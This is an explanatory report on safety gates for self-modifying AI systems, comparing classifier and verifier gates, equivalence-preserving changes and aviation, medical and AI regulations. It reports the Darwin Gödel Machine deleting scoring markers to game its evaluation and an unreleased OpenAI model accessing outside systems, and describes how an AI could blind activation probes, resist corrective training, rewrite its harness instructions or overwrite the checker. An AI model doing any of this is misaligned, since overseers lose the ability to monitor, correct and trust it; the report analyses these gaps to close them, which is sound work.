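For a finite series, Scrivens gives an exact ceiling. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of equal width whose centers are Δ standard deviations apart. With N changes and a total risk of B, a classifier can accept at most

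N·Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(B/N) + Δ)

safe changes on average, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a million changes, B = 1 and Δ = 1, the ceiling is 87. Scrivens contrasts this with 500,000 for a verifier that never makes a mistake and accepts half of all safe changes.

The ceiling depends heavily on Δ, which a gate can increase by testing more. If safe and unsafe candidates differ by a fixed amount in how often they comply with harmful requests, Δ grows with the square root of the number of test prompts. Using about 23 times as many prompts would raise Δ from 1 to 4.75, and the formula would then also give 500,000. The result is a serious limit for gates that always use the same amount of evidence, but much less so for gates that can test more as the series gets longer. More testing wouldn't help against hidden behavior that the prompts never trigger.

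In the companion paper's experiments, the classifiers judged changes on very weak evidence. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on changes to a simulated robot's controller, and all of them failed the dual conditions. Most of them looked only at the controller's parameters, or at summaries such as the parameters' average, without running the controller. In three other simulated robots, Δ was between 0.06 and 0.09, so the features barely distinguished safe changes from unsafe ones.

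### A ball around the original

Scrivens's alternative is a verifier that accepts any small enough change. It requires a safety margin m, the distance between the original's behavior and the nearest unsafe behavior. It also requires a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the behavior can change per unit of change in the parameters. The verifier accepts a candidate if its parameters are less than r = m/L away from the original's, so the accepted candidates form a ball of radius r around the original. Their behavior differs from the original's by less than L × m/L = m, so it can't be unsafe.

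For example, one simulated robot never came closer than 0.326 to an obstacle, and its Lipschitz constant was about 44.6, so the radius was 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 changes, and all were safe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a simulation.

However, these changes were about a thirtieth of the size of those the classifiers judged. The ball would have accepted fewer than one in a million changes of that larger size. The comparison of 87 with 500,000 accepted changes therefore overstates how well the verifier performed.

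| System | What "safe" means | Source of L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot controllers with 84 to 17,408 parameters | The robot avoids obstacles on a fixed list of routes | Proof | Every tested change inside the ball was safe |
| Robot arm with obstacles | The arm stays out of marked zones | Estimate | The gate accepted six unsafe changes in one of five runs |
| GPT-2 | Perplexity stays below twice its starting value | Estimate | 50 of 50 tested changes inside the ball were safe |
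| Qwen2.5-7B | The model passes a test with 10 or 50 adversarial prompts | Estimate | The final model passed the 10-prompt test and failed the 50-prompt test |

In the GPT-2 test, Scrivens added 147,456 trainable parameters to the model and fine-tuned them briefly. The fine-tuned model had a perplexity of 16.3, and any version with a perplexity below 32.6 counted as safe. A model that fluently answered every harmful request would have passed. The test shows that small random changes don't ruin a model's ability to predict text, but it provides little evidence about how they affect refusals or honesty.

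The Lipschitz constant is also uncertain. Scrivens estimated it from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five. In a space with 147,456 dimensions, the slope along a random direction is typically only about 1/384 of the steepest slope, so the largest of 100 estimates, even multiplied by five, could be more than 20 times too low. This matters because training doesn't move in random directions, and an attacker would look for the steepest one.

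This might not have mattered for GPT-2, because Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, while the formula gives 16.3/0.168, or about 97. Of 100 changes outside this smaller ball, 92 were also safe, so its edge was far from the real boundary.

Using a proved constant instead of an estimated one removes the uncertainty but makes the ball much smaller. For the controller with 17,408 parameters, the radius fell from 0.024 to 0.00003. Scrivens describes computing a proved constant for a large language model as the main open problem.

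Like any gate that compares weights, the ball would also reject harmless changes such as reordering hidden neurons.

### Moving the ball

As long as the ball stays centered on the original, it limits the total change, just as a comparison with the original does. But a system soon reaches its edge. Scrivens then tests the current version and, if it passes, draws a new ball around it. This can repeat indefinitely, so the total change has no limit.

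When Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps in this way, the gate moved the ball 42 times. The final parameters were 234 radii from the original parameters. The model's error on its training text fell by 82%, so the changes affected its behavior.

In this procedure, the safety of the series depends on the test that approves each new center. Scrivens first used ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed every time. In another run, with 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 tests and still counted as unsafe at the end. Scrivens presents these runs as a demonstration of the mechanism, not of the model's safety.

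The margin can also shrink with each move. In one run of the robot arm with obstacles, it fell from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten balls as training pushed the arm closer to the forbidden zones. In another run, the gate accepted six unsafe changes out of 400 checks, so the estimated constant must have been too low. In a version without obstacles, the margin roughly doubled because the improvements also made the arm safer.

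### Gates that rely on tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops the Gödel machine's proof requirement. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code, while its underlying language model stays fixed. The system picks an earlier version from an archive, has it propose a change to itself and tests the result on programming problems. It adds working versions to the archive. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on the SWE-bench test rose from 20% to 50%.

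A higher score on programming problems doesn't show that a change is safe. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agent from falsely reporting that it had used its tools. Some versions of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false reports. The agent should not have been able to edit those markers.

SAHOO, a 2026 framework for systems that improve themselves repeatedly, monitors drift directly with a "goal drift index" that combines differences in meaning, wording, structure and distribution. It also checks fixed constraints, such as whether code has valid syntax, and estimates the risk that a new round will undo earlier gains. These measures would catch many changes that a benchmark score misses. But SAHOO still evaluates a system by features of its outputs, so it is a classifier in Scrivens's sense and can make mistakes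 that add up over a long series of modifications.

### Useful changes that make learning harder

A series of self-modifications can harm a system even if each one is proved useful. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a system that modifies itself only after proving that the change immediately increases its utility. If utility rewards a better fit to the available data and, even slightly, a more flexible model, the system may keep making its model more flexible until it can no longer learn reliably.

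Wang and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three, because lines can separate three suitably placed points in every way, but no set of four. A family with no such limit can fit any labels, so a good fit to the training data is no evidence that the model will be right about new data. They prove that learning remains reliable for every possible data source if and only if there is a fixed limit on the VC dimension of all the models the system could reach.

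The proposed gate has two requirements. The new model must belong to a family with a VC dimension of at most K, and it must make clearly fewer errors than the old model on separate validation data. For K = 100 and 10,000 validation examples, the error rate must fall by more than about 20 percentage points, ignoring a constant factor. With a million examples, it must fall by more than about 2 points. A gate this strict would reject most small improvements.

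The guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of changes grows, because it holds simultaneously for every model in a family fixed before the tests began. This family has the same role as the fixed original in an equivalence permission.

In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a system can keep performing well while becoming harder to correct. In a small experiment, they stopped training one model early and let another continue. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The same corrective training then improved the first model by 0.50 percentage points and the second by 0.44. The evidence is weak because results varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points between runs.

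Permission to make behavior-preserving changes doesn't limit a system's flexibility, since the system can add neurons with outgoing weights of zero without changing its behavior. A gate that limits the VC dimension could reject the larger model before further training.

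## What a system can change while its outputs stay the same

Suppose a gate accepts only candidates that give the same outputs as the original on every input. An AI system under this rule can still become much cheaper to run, so it can do more on the same budget. It can also rearrange its internals in ways that disable monitoring or alter the effect of later training. Unless the rule covers more than the model, the system can also rewrite the prompts, memory and tools that turn the model into an agent.

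### The same replies at a tenth of the price

If each reply costs a tenth as much, the same budget pays for ten times as many. The extra replies matter most for tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as finding an input that crashes a program, because one success is enough.

Suppose a model solves such a task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.95<sup>n</sup>. Going from 10 attempts to 100 therefore raises the chance of at least one success from 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40% to 99%, even though the quality of each reply stays the same.

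The gain is smaller if the model can't solve some tasks at all. Suppose it never solves half of the tasks and solves the other half in 10% of attempts, so its average is also 5%. Ten attempts per task then solve 33% of the tasks and 100 attempts solve 50%, and further attempts add almost nothing. If nobody can recognize a correct answer, extra attempts help much less.

Attackers also benefit if the candidate lets them make more attempts, even though it refuses each request exactly as often as the original did. If a jailbreak works once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 100 attempts and about 63% in 1,000.

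Using less compute per token also allows longer reasoning. The gate can fix the maximum reply length in the decoding settings, but the surrounding program can still feed the model's notes back to it for another round of reasoning. If the model also runs ten times as fast, an agent can do in eight hours what used to take 80.

Some earlier test results therefore no longer apply. Testers who look for dangerous abilities usually give a model a fixed number of attempts or hours. If the original failed a hacking task in ten attempts, the candidate would probably fail in ten as well. But that is weak evidence that it would fail in 100, because a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts still fails ten in a row about 60% of the time.

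### What AI-made optimizations have achieved

A tenfold saving is large for an exact change. Even speculative sampling saves much less, and most AI-made optimizations have brought smaller gains.

The best-known examples come from AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models to design algorithms. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the agent made a matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If "23% faster" means 23% more work per second, the new kernel takes 19% less time for the same work. The original kernel must then have taken up only about 5% of training time, and no speedup of it could save more than that. AlphaEvolve also made an implementation of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster.

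According to VentureBeat, the agent also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI processors, and the chip's designers checked that the new circuit was still correct. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026, Google was regularly using the agent to design its next processors. The chemistry software company Schrödinger used it to make models of the forces between atoms roughly four times as fast to train and run. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. A strict equivalence permission would reject Klarna's change, because a better model gives different outputs.

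Other AI agents have since written fast kernels. In *CAKE* (2026), an agent wrote a replacement for FlashKDA, an attention kernel for a newer kind of model, without seeing the official code. Its version was 2.05 times as fast as FlashKDA, averaged over six input sizes. When the agent started from a kernel that engineers had already optimized, it cut the running time by only 18–23%. This work doesn't require a specialized AI system. In *AVO* (2026), a general-purpose coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 optimized attention kernels, and the only things added for the task were reference material and a scoring function.

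*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) points out that speedups measured on a few input sizes tend to shrink in real use. An agent in that project wrote FlashAttention kernels for two generations of Nvidia processors, and several of the decisive gains came from outside the kernels. One came from a copying step that had taken 38 microseconds per call. The version for the newer processors has about 10,200 lines and chooses among several kernels depending on the input. A gate would also have to check the code that makes this choice, since a correct kernel is no use if the program calls it on inputs it can't handle.

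### Has this sped up AI development?

Faster kernels could speed up the research that produces the next faster kernel, but so far there is little sign of a runaway effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work and humans remained involved. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, Argon's model card lists Google DeepMind's danger thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 31% chance that the lab will report crossing one of its alert thresholds before the end of 2027.

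The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic in an interview on November 29. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

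The two accounts are compatible. AI can do a large share of many tasks while the steps that need people still limit the speed of the whole process, just as making a kernel 23% faster can save 1% of training time. The October assessment also predates the last of the four releases, but it is stronger evidence than the interview remark, which doesn't measure how much faster the work went.

A permission to make only equivalent changes would exclude much of what Kavukcuoglu described. According to Faisal's article, AI systems help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models. New architectures and training data normally produce a model with different outputs. A system limited to equivalent changes could only improve its efficiency, and there is a limit to how efficient a given model can be on given hardware. Once a kernel reads the weights as fast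 as the memory can deliver them, rewriting it won't make it read them any faster, though better chips would raise the limit.

### Internals that monitors can no longer read

Developers can monitor a model's internals as well as its replies. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and estimates, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. Developers train a probe on one model's activations, but another model can produce the same outputs with different activations.

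Suppose a probe reads the first entry of a two-entry vector and raises an alarm if that entry is above 1. On some input, the original model produces (3, 4), so the alarm goes off. The candidate, whose internal coordinates are rotated by 90 degrees, produces (−4, 3) on the same input, so the alarm stays off. The logits are identical because the candidate's next matrix undoes the rotation.

If the operator knows which rotation the system applied, they can fix this by rotating the probe as well. The probe would then read the second entry, which is 3, and raise the alarm as before. If the gate accepts arbitrary new code with an equivalence proof, the system could scramble the vectors before a monitored layer and unscramble them afterwards, and a simple probe might find nothing even after retraining.

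A transformation that preserves outputs can also remove information that monitors use. Suppose a model computes whether a conversation looks like a test but never uses the result. An optimizer that removes unused computation would delete that step, and a probe that read the result would lose its signal. Ordinary speedups can have a similar effect. FlashAttention, for example, never stores the full table of attention weights, so a monitor that relied on this table would have nothing to read.

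Many developers also monitor the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The permission protects this text only if the gate counts it as output. If the gate compares only the final answers, a candidate could pass while skipping the reasoning or writing it in a shorthand that nobody can follow.

### Equal outputs, unequal gradients

Two equivalent models can respond very differently to the same training. In a network with a single neuron that computes v·ReLU(wx), multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves the output unchanged, by the same rule that allows rescaling in larger networks.

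Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. For a positive input, the gradient for v is wx and the gradient for w is vx. Suppose the input is 1 and training tries to raise the output, adding 0.01 times the gradient to each weight:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| w and v | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Output before training | 1 | 1 |
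| Gradient for w | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient for v | 1 | 10 |
| w and v after one step | 1.01 and 1.01 | 10.001 and 0.2 |
| Output after one step | 1.02 | 2.00 |

One training step raises the original network's output by 2% but doubles the rescaled network's output. Adam, a common training method, narrows this gap by adjusting for the size of the gradients. Its first step would raise the rescaled network's output to about 1.10.

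The step also increases w by 1% in the original network but by only 0.01% in the rescaled one. In a neuron with many inputs, the incoming weights determine what the neuron responds to, and the outgoing weight determines how strongly it affects the next layer. Training the rescaled network would therefore mostly change the strength of that effect and hardly change what the neuron responds to.

If an operator retrained the rescaled model with the original's settings, training might become unstable or fail to correct a fault. A system could choose the scales to cause this, and a gate that compared only outputs would accept the result. Llama 3.1's feed-forward blocks allow the same kind of rescaling, so the problem isn't limited to networks with ReLUs.

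After a system adds neurons with outgoing weights of zero, quantization can make them affect its outputs, as further training can. Quantization rounds weights to a grid that runs from the smallest weight in a group to the largest. The grid doesn't always include zero, so the zero weights can become nonzero.

### What lies outside the weights

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To act as an agent, it needs a harness, the software that builds its prompts, stores its memory, runs its tools and controls when it stops. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that revise their own harness while the model's weights stay fixed, so the model would pass even a test of bitwise equality.

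Changing the harness can affect performance more than switching to a new model. On SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.5 scored 37% with its initial harness. HarnessOpt improved the harness's spreadsheet previews, output checks and recovery from failed tools. Together with a set of written instructions, these changes raised the score to 86%. The smaller GPT-5.4-nano went from 30% to 78%, slightly above the 76% that GPT-5.5 reached with an earlier method that revised only the instructions.

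Agents can also make their own tools and keep them. In a simulated office task, the coding agent Codex wrote tools for looking up and summarizing data, which cut its tool calls from 13 to 3. The first task took 55% longer than without the new tools, but the agent saved tokens and time from the second task on.

Prompts and memory can change an agent's behavior because they are part of the model's input. A gate that compares two models on every prompt establishes that they give the same reply to the same text, but it doesn't control which text the model receives. If an agent's standing instructions include a line that forbids deleting files and the agent removes it, or if the agent stores a note that the owner has approved all deletions, its behavior changes even though the model stays the same.

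Requiring the whole agent to behave as before would be too strict, because an agent that remembers anything will behave differently afterwards. Wei and colleagues suggest a useful boundary. They count learning a reusable procedure or changing what the memory keeps as a revision of the harness, but not adding to a log or shortening a long conversation under fixed rules. A gate could require approval for revisions and allow the other changes. The boundary is imperfect, since a stored note can work as an instruction.

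The checker is part of the surrounding software too. In the systems Wei and colleagues define, an agent may revise its internal checks but not the final assessment that scores its work. The Darwin Gödel Machine showed why this separation matters when it removed the markers its scoring program relied on. An equivalence gate also depends on the stored copy of the original, the list of approved settings and the compiler that builds the candidate. If the system overwrites the stored original with its candidate, the two will match perfectly in every later comparison.

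### Flaws that equivalence preserves

An equivalent candidate keeps even the faults that nobody has discovered yet, and a strict gate would block any attempt to fix them, because a fixed model gives different answers. If the original recommends a software library and researchers later find a security hole in it, every later version will keep recommending that library.

Making a model cheaper to run can make an existing flaw more serious. Suppose a model gives a disastrous reply once in 10 million requests. At a million requests a day, that happens about every ten days. If the lower price attracts ten times as many requests, it happens about once a day, even though the model is no worse. Reviewers who could read 1% of the replies can now read only 0.1%. Extra copies of the model could help with the reviewing, but they would miss the same kinds of errors.

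The permission therefore gives no reason to trust a system if the original model was unsafe. If the approved model had harmful goals and hid them during testing, a gate that enforced perfect equivalence would preserve those goals and let the system pursue them with fewer resources.

### What the permission achieves

Allowing only behavior-preserving changes rules out the changes within the model that worry people most about self-modification. A new goal matters only if it leads the model to act differently in some situation, and a strict gate rejects any change that alters the outputs. The model can't gain new skills either. A task it solves once in a billion attempts stays out of reach even if each attempt takes a tenth of the compute.

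Earlier safety test results also still apply. If the original refused 98% of the requests in a test, the candidate will refuse the same share, apart from sampling randomness, so nobody has to repeat the test. This holds for every test that depends only on the outputs and gives both models the same number of attempts. Earlier results may not apply to a compressed model, because compression can change the outputs.

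The rule is also unusually clear. Checking whether two outputs have the same bits requires no judgment about what is harmful, so two parties who distrust each other can run the comparison separately and get the same answer. If a problem appears, the operator can restore the original system and lose only the gains in speed and memory.

An equivalence permission, which allows only changes that preserve a model's behavior, blocks new goals and skills, as a complete ban on self-modification would. Unlike a ban, it keeps many of the savings that are worth a great deal to companies with large computing bills. It controls only how the model responds to a given input, so other rules must control how often the model runs, with what inputs and under whose supervision.

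### Conditions that would close the gaps

| What the permission leaves free | Added condition | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts, more copies and longer reasoning | Caps on tokens, attempts and simultaneous copies | The savings can't all go into more work |
| Activations that monitors can't read | Preserved activations at the monitored layers, or matching changes to the monitors | Some faster kernels fail the check |
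| A different response to training | All later training starts from the original's weights | The system must repeat its optimizations afterwards |
| New prompts, tools, memory rules and surrounding code | Separate approval for each change | The agent adapts more slowly |
| Changes to the checker | A checker on hardware that the system can't modify | Extra equipment and staff |
| Existing flaws | Thorough tests of the original and a separate procedure for repairs | Each repaired model needs a new approval |

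A cap on computing time lets a system produce more as it becomes more efficient. If an operator limits a system to 1,000 processor-hours a day and it becomes ten times as efficient, it can produce ten times as many tokens within the same limit. A cap on tokens or attempts avoids this problem, but it requires a meter outside the system and servers from which the weights can't leak, since a copy running elsewhere wouldn't be subject to the cap. The operator could raise the cap after repeating the tests for dangerous abilities with the larger budget.

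A requirement to preserve every activation exactly would exclude rotations, reordered neurons and many fast kernels. A less restrictive rule would cover only the layers that the monitors read. If the operator applies the transformation with a trusted tool, the tool can also adjust the probes to match. Adjusting the probes can't recover information that the candidate no longer computes, so the gate should also compare the probes' readings on test prompts before and after the transformation.

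Changes to the harness are meant to change what the agent does, so they can't be judged by whether its outputs stay the same. Wei and colleagues propose testing each change on new tasks. With 10 candidates in each of 100 rounds and 1,000 new tasks per round, a change must lower the measured failure rate by more than 14 percentage points to be accepted. With this threshold, there is at most a 5% chance that any of the accepted changes makes the average result worse. The average can still improve while safety gets worse on one kind of task, so the gate would need a separate test for safety-relevant behavior.

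Some companies already sell controls that sit outside an agent's software. *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push* (Cross, 2026) describes a platform that Nvidia launched in September 2026. Part of it runs on separate network processors and can isolate a misbehaving agent within milliseconds. The platform doesn't check whether two models are equivalent, but an equivalence gate could use the same kind of separation, keeping the original model's files and the comparison program on a machine that the agent has no permission to write to.

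## Rules that already separate equivalent changes from new models

Regulators in aviation and medicine already decide how much evidence a changed product needs. Their rules, and newer ones for AI, allow some changes without a full new approval. None requires identical outputs on every input. Aviation comes closest, by checking the converted model against the trained one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a list of changes in advance, and AI laws mostly let developers judge whether a change is big enough to matter.

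### Aviation: checking the model that flies

Developers train a model on large computers, but an aircraft runs it on a much smaller processor, so engineers have to convert it and often compress it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats the trained model and the converted one, called the inference model, as separate things to verify. EASA (2021), a report written with the company Daedalean, describes a W-shaped process. The developer trains the model and verifies the training, then implements the model for the aircraft, verifies the result and finally checks the complete system against its requirements. EASA's guidance also has separate chapters on implementing the trained model and verifying the inference model.

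The applicant must identify each conversion or optimization and show that it hasn't harmed the properties the model was required to have. The model's outputs don't have to stay the same. Checking the required properties is worthwhile because compression can change a flight path a great deal, as it did in Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's collision avoidance test.

The industry bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 or ED-324, which was still a draft in August 2025. In conventional avionics, engineers trace source code back to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) explain that this doesn't work for a trained model, because no requirement specifies what an individual weight should be.

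One way to fill the gap is to describe the trained model unambiguously, including its weights and operations, and check the aircraft's program against that description. An exact replication computes what the description specifies, while an approximate one only has to stay within a stated tolerance.

A quantized model counts as exact only if the engineers quantize it before writing the description. The description then specifies 8-bit arithmetic, which the aircraft's program can match exactly. If they quantize the model afterwards, the program can only approximate the description. A gate for self-modification could follow the same order. People would test and approve the quantized model as a new original, and the system could then make only exact changes to it.

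These rules assume that the model stays fixed in service. They cover one conversion by the manufacturer, not a system that keeps rewriting itself.

### Medicine: approving a change before anyone makes it

A company normally needs a new authorization from the FDA to significantly change an approved medical device. With a predetermined change control plan, it can make preapproved changes without a separate authorization for each one, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains. The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

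According to FDA (2024), a plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact. The changes, such as retraining the software to read images from another type of scanner, must be specific enough to test. The methods include the test data, the statistical analysis and the score a new version must reach before the company releases it.

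Suppose a program finds strokes on brain scans, and its plan allows retraining as long as the program still detects at least 90% of strokes. A retrained version detects 91% of the strokes in 500 test scans. If the plan requires 95% confidence, this version fails, because its true rate could be as low as 88.9%. With the same 91% on about 2,200 scans, it would pass. As in an equivalence test, a change can fail because there is too little data.

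Under the plan, the device stays "the same" in that it keeps its intended use and meets the agreed criteria, but the new version can give different answers from the old one. Many of the permitted changes are meant to improve the device, and a rule that allowed only strictly equivalent changes would forbid them. A change outside the plan, or one tested differently from how the plan specifies, may need a new submission, as may a significant change to the plan itself.

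The impact assessment also addresses drift by comparing the device after each change with the device before any changes, and it covers the combined effect of all the changes. A company therefore can't justify a long series of updates only by showing that each version is close to the one before.

### Europe: one model with many versions

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced, which it calls models with systemic risk. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mention distillation and quantization as reasons it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The Commission therefore defines "model" broadly, so that everything a provider does to a model after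 the start of its main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle.

This doesn't declare the versions equivalent. The AI Act doesn't require official approval for these models, so a quantized version has no approval to inherit. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess the risks itself throughout the model's life, so the same duties apply to the quantized version. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

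A different test applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold would be 10<sup>25</sup>.

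Quantization takes almost no training compute, so it would never reach this threshold, yet it made some of Kadadekar's models refuse far less often. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to lost safety behavior, though it may be a reasonable one for new abilities.

The rules also treat a distilled model differently depending on who trains it. Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters learns from a trillion tokens generated by a teacher with 70 billion. By the Commission's formula of six operations per parameter per token, training takes about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. If the text isn't public, generating it also counts, which adds roughly 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The compute that trained the teacher doesn't count, so the total is only about 2% of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, and an outside company's student would not be presumed to pose systemic risk. If the teacher's own provider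 trained the same student, the guidelines would seem to treat it as a version of the teacher, with all the teacher's duties.

### When Europe requires a new assessment

Providers can meet these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Under the code, they run quick evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as after a certain amount of time or compute. A provider must also update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. If a deliberate change to the model is the cause, the provider must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the changed version, but it can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

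The Code's examples of such reasons include material changes in a model's capabilities, tendencies and resources. The Code mentions further training, new tools and more computing power at run time, but not compression. A quantized model that refuses fewer requests would still qualify, because its tendencies have changed. But the provider would first have to discover the change, which a quality test might not reveal.

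The Code also covers some of the risks that remain when outputs stay the same. The glossary and appendices in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's safety rules, list faster operation, rapid inference and running many copies as possible sources of systemic risk. A kernel that makes a model ten times as fast without changing any output could therefore require a new assessment, even though it would pass an equivalence gate. Samwald and colleagues also ask providers to report when a model's written reasoning becomes harder for people to read.

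Providers can skip some requirements, such as using outside evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already assessed. Kris Yotam's wiki page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarizes the test as comparable benchmark results and a similar architecture. Most quantized models have the same architecture as their originals and score nearly the same on ordinary benchmarks, so exempting them is safe only if the benchmarks also measure safety-relevant behavior.

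### New York: distilled models in, then out

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). An amendment in March 2026 removed the distillation clause. It also removed a requirement for annual independent audits and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

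The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the compute of the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or other material modifications. A quantized frontier model appears to remain a frontier model, because it still contains the results of the original training. A small student model trained from scratch on a frontier model's replies appears to fall outside the law, unless its own training exceeds the compute threshold. If the student starts from a pruned copy of the teacher's weights, the teacher's training may also count. Two students with equal abilities could have different legal status depending on how their training began.

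Developers must publish a new transparency report when they release a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The law doesn't define the phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. They can be fined up to $1 million for breaking their framework and up to $3 million for each later violation, but a developer could comply easily by choosing a lax definition.

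The duty to publish also applies only when outsiders get access to the model, so a company could let a system modify itself internally without publishing anything. Large developers do have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

### Developers' own frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) responds mainly to greater capability. It calls for evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases. It covers updates and distilled models that are unexpectedly more capable, as well as major changes in how OpenAI deploys a model, but has no specific rule for quantization or a new serving program. A compressed model that was no more capable but refused less often could therefore be released without a new evaluation under the framework, although other release tests might detect the change.

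OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to the EU and US state laws, applies to the models it has released. It also covers the risk that some internal models get around oversight. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test.

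### The rules side by side

| Rules | What counts as the same | Who has to show it | Who checks | What happens after drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | The converted model keeps the required properties | The applicant | The applicant's verification team, then the regulator | The applicant corrects the model or seeks approval for the change |
| FDA change control plan | The device keeps its intended use and meets criteria set in advance | The manufacturer | The FDA reviews the plan, and the manufacturer tests each change | The manufacturer withholds the change or makes a new submission |
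| EU guidelines and Code | Any later version by the same provider is the same model, but material changes need assessment | The provider | The provider, sometimes outside evaluators, and the AI Office | A new full assessment before the changed version's release |
| RAISE Act | The version isn't "substantially modified" by the developer's own definition | The developer | Mainly the developer, with reports to a state office | A new transparency report at release |
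| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The existing evaluations still apply | OpenAI | OpenAI | A new evaluation, mainly if capability has increased |

The starting point for measuring drift also differs. The FDA compares each change with the device as it was before any changes. The EU's Code requires providers to report on their most capable models every six months unless nothing has changed since the last report. Each report sets a new starting point for that exception, so small changes could add up unnoticed.

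### How well the rules work

It is too early to tell whether most of these rules catch harmful changes. New York's law isn't in force yet, and the Commission could not enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. The FDA's plans have a longer record, but approval shows only that reviewers found a plan acceptable. To show that the plans work, researchers would need to compare failures in devices updated under a plan with failures in devices that went through a new review each time.

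The experiments on compressed models are indirect evidence for aviation's second check, because tests run before a model is converted can miss changes that the conversion causes. They are also indirect evidence for the FDA's requirement to fix criteria in advance, as long as the criteria include safety-relevant behavior, and against using compute, general capability or benchmark scores alone to decide whether a model needs new safety tests.

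### When the system proposes the change

The FDA's approach would suit a self-modifying system best. People could approve a short list of changes in advance, such as 8-bit quantization with a fixed tool, along with the tests each modified model must pass. The system could choose from the list but not alter the list or the tests. The FDA's guidance allows for software that implements planned changes automatically. The tests would also need new prompts for each modified model.

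Aviation's practice of checking the converted model on its actual hardware would also carry over, as would the EU's attention to speed and computing power. Under all these rules, a company remains responsible for its product, so an operator should not be able to avoid responsibility for a harmful change by saying the AI system proposed it.

Letting the developer define a substantial change would not carry over to self-modification, because a system in the developer's place could define its own changes as minor, which would amount to editing the gate. Fines may deter a company, but they give a model no clear reason to behave differently. A system that made ten changes a week would make about 260 between two six-monthly reports, so the gate would have to check every change as it happened.

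The EU's Code also lists the ability to self-improve as a possible source of systemic risk. Giving a system permission to make equivalent changes to itself could therefore require a full assessment before it makes any.
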